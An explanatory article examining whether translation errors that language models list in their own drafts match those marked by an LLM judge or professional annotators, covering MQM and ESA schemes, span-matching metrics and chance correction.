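# Do the Errors a Language Model Finds in Its Own Output Match Those Marked by Independent Experts?

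## What is an evaluate-then-refine loop, and what is an error annotation?

In an evaluate-then-refine loop, a language model writes a draft, lists the errors in it, and rewrites the draft using that list. The same model usually does all three steps. Developers like the method because it needs no extra training, only more computing time per text. The method relies on the model's list matching the errors in the draft. One way to test this is to have someone who did not write the draft, such as a professional translator, list its errors too, and then compare the two lists.

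### The loop, step by step

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out an early and influential version of the loop, modelled on the way people revise their own writing. It has three steps:

$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}}, x)$$

$$f_t = M(p_{\text{fb}}, x, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}}, x, y_0, f_0, \ldots, y_t, f_t)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x$ is the task, and each $p$ is a prompt containing the instructions for one step. The first line produces a draft $y_0$, the second produces feedback $f_t$ on the current draft, and the third produces a revision. The third step takes every earlier draft and its feedback as input, so that past mistakes can inform the revision. The second and third steps repeat for a set number of rounds (at most four in these experiments) or until the feedback contains a signal that the draft needs no more work.

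A later draft isn't always better. When Madaan and colleagues had a model invent acronyms, a revision could improve one quality and damage another, so they had the model score its drafts on several qualities and used the scores to choose among them. A loop can therefore reject a revision and keep an earlier draft.

Feedback in *Self-Refine* was free text, which is hard to compare with an expert's marks. Loops for translation often produce more itemised feedback. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, ran one on long literary texts. The model received the full source document and its own full translation, then went through the translation one segment (usually a sentence) at a time. For each error, it had to give a type, a severity, the faulty words and an explanation. A self-diagnosis is a list like this that a model makes of the errors in its own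 draft before revising it. *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) presents a two-stage version of the loop for specialised translation.

In general refinement, the user asks the model for a better version of the draft without including the list. Tan and colleagues ran both strategies for up to four rounds with the same source text, draft and context, so comparing them gives a fair idea of what the list contributes.

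### One sentence through the loop

*TEaR* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of a translation loop of this kind, gives a short real example. The Chinese source is "我惊愕了,音质竟然是环绕3D立体!" A human translator translated it as "I was astounded to discover that the sound quality was surround 3D!" The model's draft was "I was amazed that the sound quality was actually 3D surround!"

GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model now several generations old, then listed the errors in this draft under two conditions, one with only instructions and the other with three annotated translations added as examples. Feng and colleagues used GPT-4, a stronger model, with human assistance to make an independent list, which they treated as their gold standard. A purely human list would be a cleaner comparison, but this one is close enough to show the format.

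| Who made the list | Category | Severity | Span | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, instructions only | Accuracy: mistranslation | Critical | "was actually" | The error stops the reader from understanding the text |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, with three examples | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | "actually" | Wrong word for 竟然 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, with three examples | Style: awkward | Minor | "I was amazed that" | None |
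| GPT-4 with human assistance | Style: awkward | Minor | "I was amazed that" | None |

The word 竟然 shows that the speaker did not expect something, and "actually" is a fair translation. The error is "amazed", which is too mild for 惊愕. The first list therefore has the wrong words, the wrong category and the highest possible severity, and it omits the only error on the gold-standard list. The second list includes that error and a spurious one.

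Given the first list, the model returned its draft unchanged. Given the second, it replaced "amazed" with "astonished" and left "actually" alone, the same revision it made from the gold-standard list. The spurious entry did no harm in this case, so a wrong entry does not always cause a wrong edit. One example is not enough to tell how often such entries are harmless.

### MQM and ESA

The labels in the table come from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that grew out of two European Union research projects between 2012 and 2018. MQM is a framework from which each user picks the error types they need. Much later research uses the error types that Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) selected in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. An annotator reads the translation beside its source, highlights each faulty stretch of text (the span), and assigns it a category and a severity.

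Four categories matter most here:

- **Accuracy** covers meaning: mistranslated words, omissions, additions and text left in the source language.
- **Fluency** covers the correctness of the target language, including grammar, spelling, punctuation and register (for example, an informal pronoun in a formal letter).
- **Style** covers phrasing that is correct but awkward.
- **Terminology** covers terms that are non-standard, wrong for the context or inconsistent.

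Annotators also use smaller categories, such as date and currency formats, and a special label, non-translation, for a segment too garbled to annotate error by error.

Annotators judge the severity of an error separately. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, typically because it significantly changes the meaning, while a minor error is noticeable but loses no meaning. Freitag and colleagues also allowed a neutral label, with no penalty, for matters of taste. Many MQM schemes include a critical level, and other researchers have kept it. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because its definition often depends on what the text is for, and they expected annotators to distinguish major from critical errors subjectively.

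To turn a list into a score, researchers add up a weight for each error, and the weights differ from scheme to scheme:

| Severity | Freitag and colleagues | Original MQM recommendation | Automatic evaluation by Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 (0.1 for punctuation) | 1 | 1 |
| Major | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Critical | Not used | 100 | 5 |

Freitag and colleagues' scheme penalizes a non-translation by 25 points. For a major error, they tried values from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between ranking translation systems stably and telling them apart. The weight is therefore a convention for ranking systems and doesn't measure how much harm an error does.

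The choice of weights can greatly change the score of a short error list. In the surround-sound example, the gold-standard list gets a 1-point penalty under all three schemes. The list with one major and one minor error gets 6, 11 or 4 points, depending on the scheme. The list with a single critical error gets 100 points under the original recommendation and 5 under Tan and colleagues' weights. Two annotators who mark the same words can still produce very different scores if they disagree about severity.

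The error lists also depend on the instructions. Freitag and colleagues told annotators to mark at most the five most severe errors per segment, and to record only the worst one when several affected the same words. In their self-diagnosis prompt, Tan and colleagues told the model to identify all errors. They named three severities (minor, major and critical) but didn't define them. A self-diagnosis and an expert's list would therefore differ somewhat even if the model and the expert detected the same errors.

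MQM is slow and needs trained annotators. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, estimate that annotating a segment with MQM can cost up to about ten times as much as giving it an overall score. Their alternative, Error Span Annotation (ESA), keeps the spans and two severities, minor and major, but drops the categories. After marking the errors, the annotator scores the segment from 0 to 100. Annotators mark omissions with a special tag because the translation has no words to highlight.

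One of their English–German examples shows how a human annotator applies this scheme. The source is "I've entered the burrata dimension." The German translation uses *habe eingegeben* ("typed in") instead of *bin eingetreten* ("stepped into"). The annotator gave the sentence 70 out of 100 and marked the auxiliary verb and the participle as separate errors. Error counts therefore depend on how annotators divide up mistakes, since this one misunderstanding counted as two errors.

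*Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) notes that ESA has recently replaced MQM in the main translation task at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), the field's annual competition. This is good for the supply of expert annotations, but ESA doesn't record error types. Its data can therefore show whether a model and an expert agree on where an error is and how serious it is, but not whether they agree on its type.

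### Why most of the evidence comes from translation

Translation is one of the few fields where professionals mark errors word by word, at scale, and publish the results. Freitag and colleagues released annotations of more than 100,000 translated segments, made by professional translators who could see the whole document. For the 2022 WMT data, *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports 15 professional annotators across three language pairs. In 2024, professional translators applied ESA to nearly 50,000 system outputs, according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025).

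The practice has continued as the systems have improved. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professionals annotated translations with ESA, and with MQM for two language pairs. The WMT (2026) task description still specifies human evaluation.

Translation also suits the question because the source text determines what the output should mean. An annotator who marks "actually" as a mistranslation can defend the mark by pointing to the Chinese word. Someone critiquing an essay or a chatbot's advice has much less evidence to cite.

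### The model, the judge and the expert

The model that wrote a draft, a second language model or a person can list the draft's errors. The first model's list is the self-diagnosis. A list from the second model or a person is an independent annotation if whoever made it had not seen the self-diagnosis. A language model used as a separate evaluator is called an LLM (large language model) judge. An expert annotation comes from a trained human, usually a professional translator.

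Researchers use judges for long documents because judges are cheap, but Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, found that a model flags fewer errors in a whole document than in the same document cut into pieces. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, annotated whole documents, its error lists averaged about 300 tokens (word fragments). Its lists for the same documents in pieces came to about 1,000 tokens. To address this, Domhan and Zhu showed the judge the full document but had it annotate one sentence at a time. Tan and colleagues adopted this method, called MQM-FSP, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

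Agreement with such a judge is weaker evidence than agreement with an expert. Domhan and Zhu mainly tested whether judges rank translation systems in the same order as human annotators, and a judge can pass that test even if its error lists are rather different from the human ones. In their experiments, a version of GPT-4o with additional training listed fewer errors on segments and single documents than the other methods did, but it still ranked the systems well.

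Judges do worse in comparisons of the marked words themselves. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) measured how often two annotators' spans overlapped on English–German and Chinese–English translations, using a score from 0 to 1. Pairs of human annotators scored 0.51. Four language models, each paired with the humans, scored between 0.39 and 0.44. Claude was not among them, so its score could be higher or lower.

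Two models may also miss the same errors. Almaghout and colleagues studied translations from English into Egyptian Arabic and found that about 60% were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Human annotators consistently gave these a zero, but the language models consistently scored them highly, despite an explicit instruction to give zero for the wrong variant. A self-diagnosis and a judge could agree perfectly on such a text and both be wrong. Nor does disagreement show that the self-diagnosis is wrong, since the judge may be mistaken.

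The most direct measurement of self-diagnosis, by Tan and colleagues, compares a model's diagnoses with the judge's. Tan and colleagues also commissioned professional translators, who marked error spans, types and severities without knowing which system had produced each text. The translators annotated first drafts from four models, including two that also appear in the self-diagnosis comparison (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B). Comparing self-diagnosis directly with expert annotation therefore looks feasible for these two, but Tan and colleagues reported only the comparison with the judge, so the link to human experts has to come from other studies.

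When the model lists an error that isn't there, it may change words that were fine, and a real error that it misses can stay in the text through every round. Tan and colleagues concluded that self-diagnosis "can sometimes lead to unnecessary edits". Users can't easily spot wrong entries from the list alone, because they have the same format as right ones, with a category, a severity and often a plausible explanation. The critical error that GPT-3.5-turbo reported in the surround-sound sentence, for example, had all three.

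## How is agreement between two error lists measured?

The usual test of a self-diagnosis is to count how many of its entries also appear in an independent annotation of the same draft. Precision is the share of reported errors that match an error in the independent annotation. Recall is the share of errors in the independent annotation that the self-diagnosis also contains. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one. If the model reports $n$ errors, the annotator marks $m$, and $k$ pairs match, then

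$$P = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{k}{m}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2k}{n+m}$$

The arithmetic is easy. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as a match.

### Two lists for one passage

In an invented example, a model translates the German text "Der Arzt gab ihr das Rezept am Donnerstag. Sie steckte es in die Tasche und ging zu Fuß nach Hause." Its draft is "The doctor gave her the prescription on Tuesday. She put it in her bag and went by foot home." An expert marks two errors: "Tuesday" should be "Thursday", and "by foot home" should be "home on foot". The model reports six errors in the same draft.

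| Listed by | Category | Severity | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Accuracy | Major | "Tuesday" |
| Expert | Fluency | Minor | "by foot home" |
| Model | Accuracy | Major | "gave her the prescription on Tuesday" |
| Model | Accuracy | Minor | "put it in" |
| Model | Fluency | Major | "The doctor" |
| Model | Style | Minor | "by foot" |
| Model | Style | Minor | "home" |
| Model | Terminology | Minor | "bag" |

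Most readers would probably say that the model noticed both problems, split one of them in two, and added three spurious errors. Tan and colleagues compared self-diagnoses with their judge's lists under three rules of increasing strictness. Applied to this passage, with each error allowed at most one partner, the rules give these results:

| What must agree | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
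| Category | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Category and severity | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Category, severity and span (overlap of at least 0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If errors only need to share a category to match, the expert's accuracy error matches one of the model's accuracy errors, and the expert's fluency error matches the model's fluency error on "The doctor". The fluency match is a coincidence, since the two errors concern different words. Also requiring the same severity removes this match, because the expert's fluency error is minor and the model's is major.

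The remaining pair fails because its spans overlap too little. Overlap is the number of characters the two spans share, divided by the number covered by at least one of them. The model's 36-character span contains the 7-character "Tuesday", so the overlap is 7/36, or 0.19. The strictest rule therefore gives an F1 of zero, even though the model's list points to both of the expert's errors fairly well. The loosest rule, by contrast, counts a coincidental match as a detection.

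### Unequal lists

No list of six errors could have scored above 0.50 on this passage. With one-to-one matching, the number of matches can't exceed the length of the shorter list, so

$$F_1 \le \frac{2\min(n,m)}{n+m}$$

The highest possible score is 1 when the lists are equally long. It falls to 0.67 when one list is twice as long as the other, 0.50 when it is three times as long, and 0.33 when it is five times as long. This matters for self-diagnosis because all five models that Tan and colleagues compared listed more errors than the judge did, in one case three times as many.

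The overlap between two human lists can be just as uneven. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) introduces RATE, a protocol in which highly skilled professional translators annotate the errors. Their annotations covered 90% of the errors in a set of ESA annotations from WMT, while the WMT annotations covered only 21% of the RATE errors. Treated as recall and precision, these percentages give an F1 of 0.34. The RATE annotators had found nearly all the errors in the WMT set and many more, but the F1 alone would suggest that the two groups mostly disagreed.

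It therefore helps to report precision and recall separately, along with the length of each list. Dividing F1 by its ceiling gives $k/\min(n,m)$, which equals recall when the self-diagnosis is the longer list. This removes the penalty for length, but it also means a model can list every error it can generate without lowering its score.

### Choices that move the figure

Tan and colleagues looked for matches within a whole document, which in their data could be up to about 2,000 words long. The category rule is generous over a long document, because a mistranslation near the start can match one near the end. Comparing the invented passage sentence by sentence removes the coincidental pair, because "The doctor" and "by foot home" are in different sentences. F1 under the category rule then falls from 0.50 to 0.25.

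The score also depends on how overlap is defined. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) divided the number of shared characters by the length of the shorter span and counted a result of at least 0.8 as a match. In one of their examples, spans of 60 and 40 characters share 34, so they match with a score of 34/40 = 0.85. Under this definition, "Tuesday" scores 7/7 = 1 because it lies wholly inside the model's span, and F1 under the strictest rule rises from 0 to 0.25. Tan and colleagues give a threshold of 0.3 but no formula, so it's unclear how they would have treated such a case.

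Changing the threshold may matter less. When Thellmann and colleagues varied theirs from 0.7 to 0.9, the F1 between GPT-5.2 and their human annotators stayed between 0.585 and 0.592. Requiring identical boundaries has a much larger effect. On a test set with one deliberately introduced error per text, Mistral-Large had an F1 of 0.34 for accuracy errors under exact matching. This rose to 0.60 when its span could extend up to three tokens beyond the true one on either side, so in many of the apparent misses the model had found the error but marked slightly too much text.

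Researchers also have to decide how to score an error that one annotator marks as a whole and another splits. The expert's "by foot home" corresponds to two of the model's entries. One-to-one matching accepts one of them and counts the other as a false positive, while many-to-one matching accepts both. If we ignore category and severity and count any shared character as a match, F1 is 0.50 with one-to-one matching and 0.67 with many-to-one. The 0.67 is above the ceiling because the ceiling applies only to one-to-one matching.

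Some measures count characters instead of pairing errors. In the invented passage, the expert marks 19 characters and the model marks 69, with 18 in common. Precision is 18/69 = 0.26, recall is 18/19 = 0.95 and F1 is 0.41. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) used a character count of this kind, with half credit for a correctly located error of the wrong severity. If the model had called the "Tuesday" error minor, its 7 shared characters would have counted as 3.5 and F1 would have dropped to 0.33.

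Omissions are hard to match by position because the missing content has no position in the translation. Thellmann and colleagues' annotators marked omissions only in the source text, so comparing positions in the translation can't match them, even if the model reports the same omission. WMT avoided this problem in its 2026 error-detection task by asking for omissions in a separate field, as none, minor or major.

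Language models are poor at counting characters, so the positions they give for a span are often wrong. Almaghout and colleagues found that, for every model they tested, at least 80% of the positions didn't match the words the model had quoted. Comparing the lists by those positions would have shown almost no agreement, however good the lists were, so they searched for the quoted words instead and used the first match.

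That repair can fail when words repeat. "Her" occurs twice in the invented passage, and a search would always find the one after "gave". Thellmann and colleagues left the position blank if the search was ambiguous, and a blank counts as a failure to match. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, trained a model to output some surrounding text with each error, so that the span can be located unambiguously.

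### Testing the measures themselves

Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) tested which measures are sound in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*. Because nobody knows the true ranking of error detectors to check a measure against, they damaged the error lists of four language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b) in known ways and looked at whether each measure's score fell. The expert annotations were MQM data from WMT 2022 to 2024.

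One kind of damage was to lengthen every reported span by adding characters on both sides, which makes the list less precise about where the errors are. F1 went up under the rule that any shared character makes a match, because longer spans are more likely to touch an expert's span. A model can therefore improve its score under this rule by highlighting more text. Under exact matching, F1 fell almost to zero after a few added characters. Perrella and colleagues consider exact matching too strict, since human annotators often disagree about boundaries.

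The bias towards long spans matters in practice. In Thellmann and colleagues' data, the median span was about 10 characters for humans, 19 for GPT-5.2 and 23 for LLaMA-4. Almaghout and colleagues also used the one-character rule for both the human agreement of 0.51 and the model scores they reported beside it, so all of these figures are probably somewhat too high.

The other kind of damage was to delete reported errors at random. The effect depended on how the researchers averaged F1. The score fell, as it should, under micro-averaging, which pools the errors from all segments and calculates F1 once. But it rose under macro-averaging, which calculates F1 for each segment and then takes the mean.

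Segments without errors can make macro-averaged F1 much higher than micro-averaged F1. A segment gets an F1 of 1 if both lists are empty for it, and 0 if only one is. Experts had marked no errors in 19% to 77% of the translations, depending on the test set. On the test set with 77%, a detector that never reported an error would have a macro-averaged F1 of about 0.77 and a micro-averaged F1 of zero.

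The choice between macro- and micro-averaging can greatly change a detector's rank. Perrella and colleagues re-scored 13 detectors on the WMT 2025 data with four different measures. The detector AutoLQA41 ranked first on all four with macro-averaging, but with micro-averaging it ranked last on three and eleventh on the other. Its recall was under 6%.

They object that counting characters gives long errors more weight than short ones, whereas MQM and ESA weigh an error by its severity. A detector could also get a perfect score by marking every faulty character as a separate error. In their example, eleven one-character errors would count as a perfect match for three misused words, although MQM would penalise eleven errors far more heavily than three.

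Perrella and colleagues recommend a measure that they call "match with partial overlap and partial credit", or MPP, with micro-averaging. It pairs reported and annotated errors one-to-one, and a pair must share at least one character. Each pair then earns credit according to how well the two spans fit:

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(r,a)} \frac{|r \cap a|}{|r|}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{(r,a)} \frac{|r \cap a|}{|a|}$$

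Here $r$ is a reported span, $a$ is the annotated span paired with it, and $|r \cap a|$ is the number of characters they share. Unpaired errors add nothing to the sums but still count in $n$ or $m$. If several pairings are possible, the measure uses the one with the highest F1.

In the invented passage, the "Tuesday" pair adds 7/36 = 0.19 to the precision total and 1 to the recall total. "By foot" adds 1 to the precision total and 7/12 = 0.58 to the recall total. Precision is 1.19/6 = 0.20, recall is 1.58/2 = 0.79 and F1 is 0.32. The next table compares these results with the other measures, all of which ignore category and severity here.

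| Measure | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MPP | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Character count | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Any shared character, one-to-one | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Any shared character, many-to-one | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

MPP looks like the best of these measures for comparing detectors, but it leaves some choices open. As proposed, it ignores severity and category. Perrella and colleagues chose one-to-one matching because MQM scores depend on the number of errors, and they accept that other purposes may need a different kind of matching. For a model about to revise its own draft, listing "by foot" and "home" as two errors might be just as useful as listing them as one.

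WMT adopted micro-averaged MPP as the primary measure for its 2026 error-detection task and added a severity adjustment. A minor error counts a quarter as much as a major one, and a pair whose severities disagree gets less credit. Other papers still use different measures. *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) uses the character count from WMT 2025, both with and without the severity adjustment. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) counts two errors as a match if they share any character, though it pools errors across segments and checks its results under other matching rules. The same F1 score can therefore mean quite different things in different papers.

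Tan and colleagues' published figures are consistent with one-to-one matching and micro-averaging. For each model, precision times the number of reported errors gives the same number of matches as recall times the number of judge errors. Macro-averaging therefore shouldn't distort their results, but the length ceiling still applies.

### Chance agreement

Some matches happen by chance, and F1 doesn't correct for them. Suppose an expert finds errors in 90 of 100 segments, and a program flags all 100 without reading any of them. The program identifies segments with errors with a precision of 0.90, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. Category matching has the same problem. If a document has one annotated error in each of four categories, a model that invents one error in each gets a perfect F1 under the category rule.

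Krippendorff's alpha is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement between the annotators, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected from assigning the same labels at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. In the example, the expert and the program disagree on 10 segments out of 100, so $D_o$ is 0.10. Together they gave 190 "error" labels and 10 "no error" labels, and two labels drawn at random from that pool differ about 9.5% of the time. Alpha is therefore about −0.05, which is a much better description than 90% agreement for a program that detected nothing.

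Thellmann and colleagues' data suggest that F1 can be much higher than chance-corrected agreement in practice. On whether a text contained any error, the F1 between each automatic annotator and the human ranged from 0.63 to 0.95, while alpha among the five automatic annotators was 0.037, barely above chance. The two measures compare different pairs of annotators, so the contrast isn't exact, but it's a good reason to distrust a high F1 on a yes-or-no question when nearly every text has errors.

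Alpha can also handle more than two annotators, and it can penalize large differences between scores more than small ones. Almaghout and colleagues used it for quality scores and for the number of errors per segment, with 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative agreement. But alpha ignores location when it is applied to counts, so two annotators who always mark the same number of major errors, but never in the same place, would have a perfect alpha.

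A variant called unitizing alpha compares where the marked spans begin and end. The five automatic annotators in Thellmann and colleagues' study scored 0.128, which is low but clearly higher than their agreement on whether there was an error.

Chance correction is less common for the spans themselves. Almaghout and colleagues switched to F1 for spans, and Tan and colleagues reported precision, recall and F1 without correcting for chance. A simple substitute would be to score each self-diagnosis against the annotation of a different document of similar length. Any category matches in those mismatched pairs would be accidental, so their F1 would roughly estimate how much of the agreement in the real comparison is due to chance.

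## How much do self-diagnosed errors overlap with an independent evaluator's?

Tan and colleagues compared the errors that five models listed in their own translations of literary texts with those listed by an LLM judge. None of the models came close to reproducing the judge's list. DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model from late 2024, listed 1,921 errors, while the judge listed 643 in the same translations. Only 174 pairs matched, even though sharing a category was enough to count as a match.

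### The drafts and the two lists

The texts were long narratives from the literary part of the WMT 2024 test data. The models translated them from English into Czech, German, Spanish, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, and from Japanese into Chinese. Each model translated a whole document at once, or in chunks of about 2,000 words if the document was longer. It then diagnosed its draft segment by segment, and the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, annotated the same draft with MQM-FSP.

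The comparison covers five of the paper's nine models: DeepSeek-V3 and four from Alibaba's Qwen family. It excludes GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, whose drafts got the judge's highest scores. The newest of the five dates from July 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

In another experiment in the paper, DeepSeek-V3's drafts for the seven language pairs totaled about 43,600 words. If the errors were counted in those same drafts, DeepSeek-V3 reported an average of one error every 23 words and the judge marked one every 68.

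### How many errors matched

The table gives the results under the three matching rules. Each cell shows precision, recall and F1 in that order.

| Model | Errors it reported | Errors the judge marked | Ratio | Category | Category and severity | Category, severity and span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,921 | 643 | 2.99 | 0.091 / 0.271 / 0.136 | 0.079 / 0.235 / 0.118 | 0.040 / 0.118 / 0.059 |
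| Qwen3-235B | 2,084 | 734 | 2.84 | 0.104 / 0.294 / 0.153 | 0.073 / 0.207 / 0.108 | 0.044 / 0.125 / 0.065 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3,391 | 1,259 | 2.69 | 0.144 / 0.388 / 0.210 | 0.115 / 0.311 / 0.168 | 0.075 / 0.203 / 0.110 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2,635 | 1,413 | 1.87 | 0.198 / 0.369 / 0.257 | 0.139 / 0.260 / 0.181 | 0.086 / 0.161 / 0.112 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,868 | 1,454 | 1.28 | 0.181 / 0.232 / 0.203 | 0.153 / 0.196 / 0.172 | 0.097 / 0.124 / 0.109 |

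Tan and colleagues published these rates but not the number of matches, which can be calculated by multiplying precision by the number of errors the model reported. For DeepSeek-V3 under the category rule, this is 0.0906 × 1,921 ≈ 174. The next table gives the counts for all five models, along with the highest F1 possible with lists of these lengths.

| Model | Matches by category | Also same severity | Also overlapping span | F1 ceiling |
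|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 174 | 151 | 76 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-235B | 216 | 152 | 92 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 488 | 391 | 255 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 521 | 367 | 227 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 338 | 285 | 181 | 0.88 |

For DeepSeek-V3, requiring the same severity removes 23 of the 174 category matches. Also requiring overlapping spans removes 75 of the remaining 151, or about half. For the other four models, the severity requirement removes 16% to 30% of the category matches, and the span requirement removes 35% to 40% of the rest.

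The matches lost at the last step could be coincidences or correct detections with overlong spans. Tan and colleagues applied the span condition only in combination with the other two, so there is no figure for location alone. The model and the judge may often have marked the same words but labelled them differently. Such an entry could still help a model revise its draft, because it points to the right place.

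The low scores are partly due to the unequal lengths of the lists. Even if DeepSeek-V3 had reported every error the judge marked, 1,278 of its own entries would have had no match, so its F1 couldn't have exceeded 0.50. Its actual F1 was 0.136, or 27% of that maximum, because it failed to report most of the errors the judge marked. Of those 643 errors, 469 had no match in its list even by category, and 567 had none under the strictest rule.

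Tan and colleagues concluded that a self-diagnosis is a "noisy intermediate supervision signal rather than a faithful MQM annotation". That seems to describe these results accurately, although drafts revised from self-diagnosed error lists did improve on average.

An F1 of 0.059 isn't comparable with the 0.51 that Almaghout and colleagues found between human annotators, because their one-character rule ignored error category and severity.

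### Why the weaker translators score higher

The judge gave DeepSeek-V3's drafts 85.7 points out of 100 and Qwen2.5-14B's 64.8, yet Qwen2.5-14B's F1 is nearly twice as high under both the loosest and the strictest rule. The judge marked 1,413 errors in Qwen2.5-14B's drafts, more than twice as many as in DeepSeek-V3's translations of the same texts, so any error Qwen2.5-14B listed was more likely to match one. Its higher F1 therefore probably doesn't mean that it is better at diagnosing errors.

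Any entry in one list could match any entry in the other, so the number of accidental matches between unrelated lists grows with the product of their lengths. Dividing the number of matches by that product is a rough correction that removes most of the effect of length. For DeepSeek-V3 under the strictest rule, 76 / (1,921 × 643) is about 62 matches per million possible pairs. The rates for the other four models, in table order, are 60, 60, 61 and 67.

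These rates are similar, even though F1 nearly doubles from the lowest model to the highest. If the judge had marked 1,454 errors in DeepSeek-V3's drafts, as it did in Qwen2.5-32B's, the same rate would have produced about 172 matches and an F1 of 0.10, close to Qwen2.5-32B's actual 0.11. Weaker drafts may also contain more blatant errors, which any two annotators would mark, but the similar rates suggest that this has little effect here.

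The correction is crude because it ignores that errors tend to cluster in difficult passages. It is still good evidence that the F1 scores mostly reflect how many errors were on each list, and that they shouldn't be used to rank the models by how well they diagnose their own errors.

### How the two prompts differ

The model and the judge worked from different prompts. The self-diagnosis prompt first tells the model that it is a text improvement assistant whose task is to make a paragraph "more natural, fluent, and coherent". It then provides both full documents and one source segment with its translation, and asks the model to identify all translation errors in the segment. After listing them, the model rates the segment as good, fair or poor. The answer template contains one sample entry, a major mistranslation.

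The judge's prompt describes an annotator of machine translation quality. The judge explains how good the segment is overall, scores it from 0 to 100, and then lists the errors. Its prompt also includes a warning that is missing from the self-diagnosis prompt: "Please only include errors and no spans that do not contain errors."

Several of these differences could make the self-diagnosis longer:

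- A model trying to make a text more natural has a reason to list phrasing that is correct but could be better.
- Nothing in its prompt discourages doubtful entries, and the sample entry may suggest that every segment has an error.
- A judge that has just given a segment 95 points would contradict itself by listing five errors. The self-diagnosing model rates the segment last, so it is under no such constraint.

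Another possible cause is that the self-diagnosis prompt pairs segments by position, for example the twelfth segment of the source with the twelfth segment of the translation. A model that translates a whole document may merge or split sentences, so that later pairs no longer correspond. A complete translation could then appear to have an omission in one segment and an addition in the next. Domhan and Zhu designed MQM-FSP to avoid this problem. Its judge gets the full source but only the translated segment to annotate, and finds the corresponding source passage itself. Tan and colleagues don't report how often segments were misaligned, so this may have been rare.

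Other researchers limit the length of the list directly, for instance to up to five errors in the prompt used in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*. Tan and colleagues didn't try giving the judge the self-diagnosis prompt, or the models the judge's prompt, which would have separated the effect of the wording from that of the model. The threefold difference in length could therefore come from the model, the prompt or the fact that the model wrote the draft.

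The wording of the prompts may also affect how often the severity ratings match. The judge's prompt defines a critical error as one that inhibits comprehension and a major error as one that disrupts the flow of the text. Minor errors do neither. These definitions mostly concern how well the text reads. "Tuesday" in place of "Thursday" reads well, so a judge that applied them literally would call it minor. Under the definition that Freitag and colleagues gave their professional annotators, it would be major because it changes the meaning. The self-diagnosis prompt doesn't define the three levels, so each model had to interpret them without guidance.

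### What could match what

Tan and colleagues describe the comparison as document by document, but the recall figures make it doubtful that two errors counted as a match wherever they appeared in a document. If the judge marks 9 errors in a document and DeepSeek-V3 reports 27, most of the judge's 9 should match one of the 27, because there are only five broad categories. Yet only 27% of the judge's errors had a match.

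One explanation is that an error could match only within its own segment. Another is that the labels had to agree in more detail, such as "accuracy/mistranslation" instead of just "accuracy". That would prevent some matches because the two prompts use different detailed labels. For terminology, the self-diagnosis prompt offers "incorrect term" and "inconsistent terminology", while the judge's prompt offers "inappropriate for context" and "inconsistent use". Unless the labels were mapped to each other, no terminology error could match. The same would apply to "unnatural", a style label that only the self-diagnosis prompt has.

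The number of matches expected by chance depends on how errors were matched. It can be roughly estimated if a match required the same segment and the same broad category. Tan and colleagues describe a segment as typically 20 to 50 words long. At the midpoint, there would be about 1,250 segments, and DeepSeek-V3 would have reported about 1.5 errors per segment. If it had scattered them at random over four equally common categories, about 32% of the judge's errors would have had a match. That figure would be 42% with the longest segments and 20% with the shortest. The actual recall was 27%, so under these assumptions the category matches could all be coincidences.

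The span matches are much less likely to be accidental. Assuming every span is three words long, two spans reach an overlap of 0.3 only if they start within one word of each other. DeepSeek-V3 reported one error every 23 words, so a span placed at random would have about a 3 in 23 chance of matching one of those errors' spans. If a quarter of those pairs also agreed on category, and half of those on severity, about 10 of the judge's 643 errors would match by chance, compared with the 76 that did.

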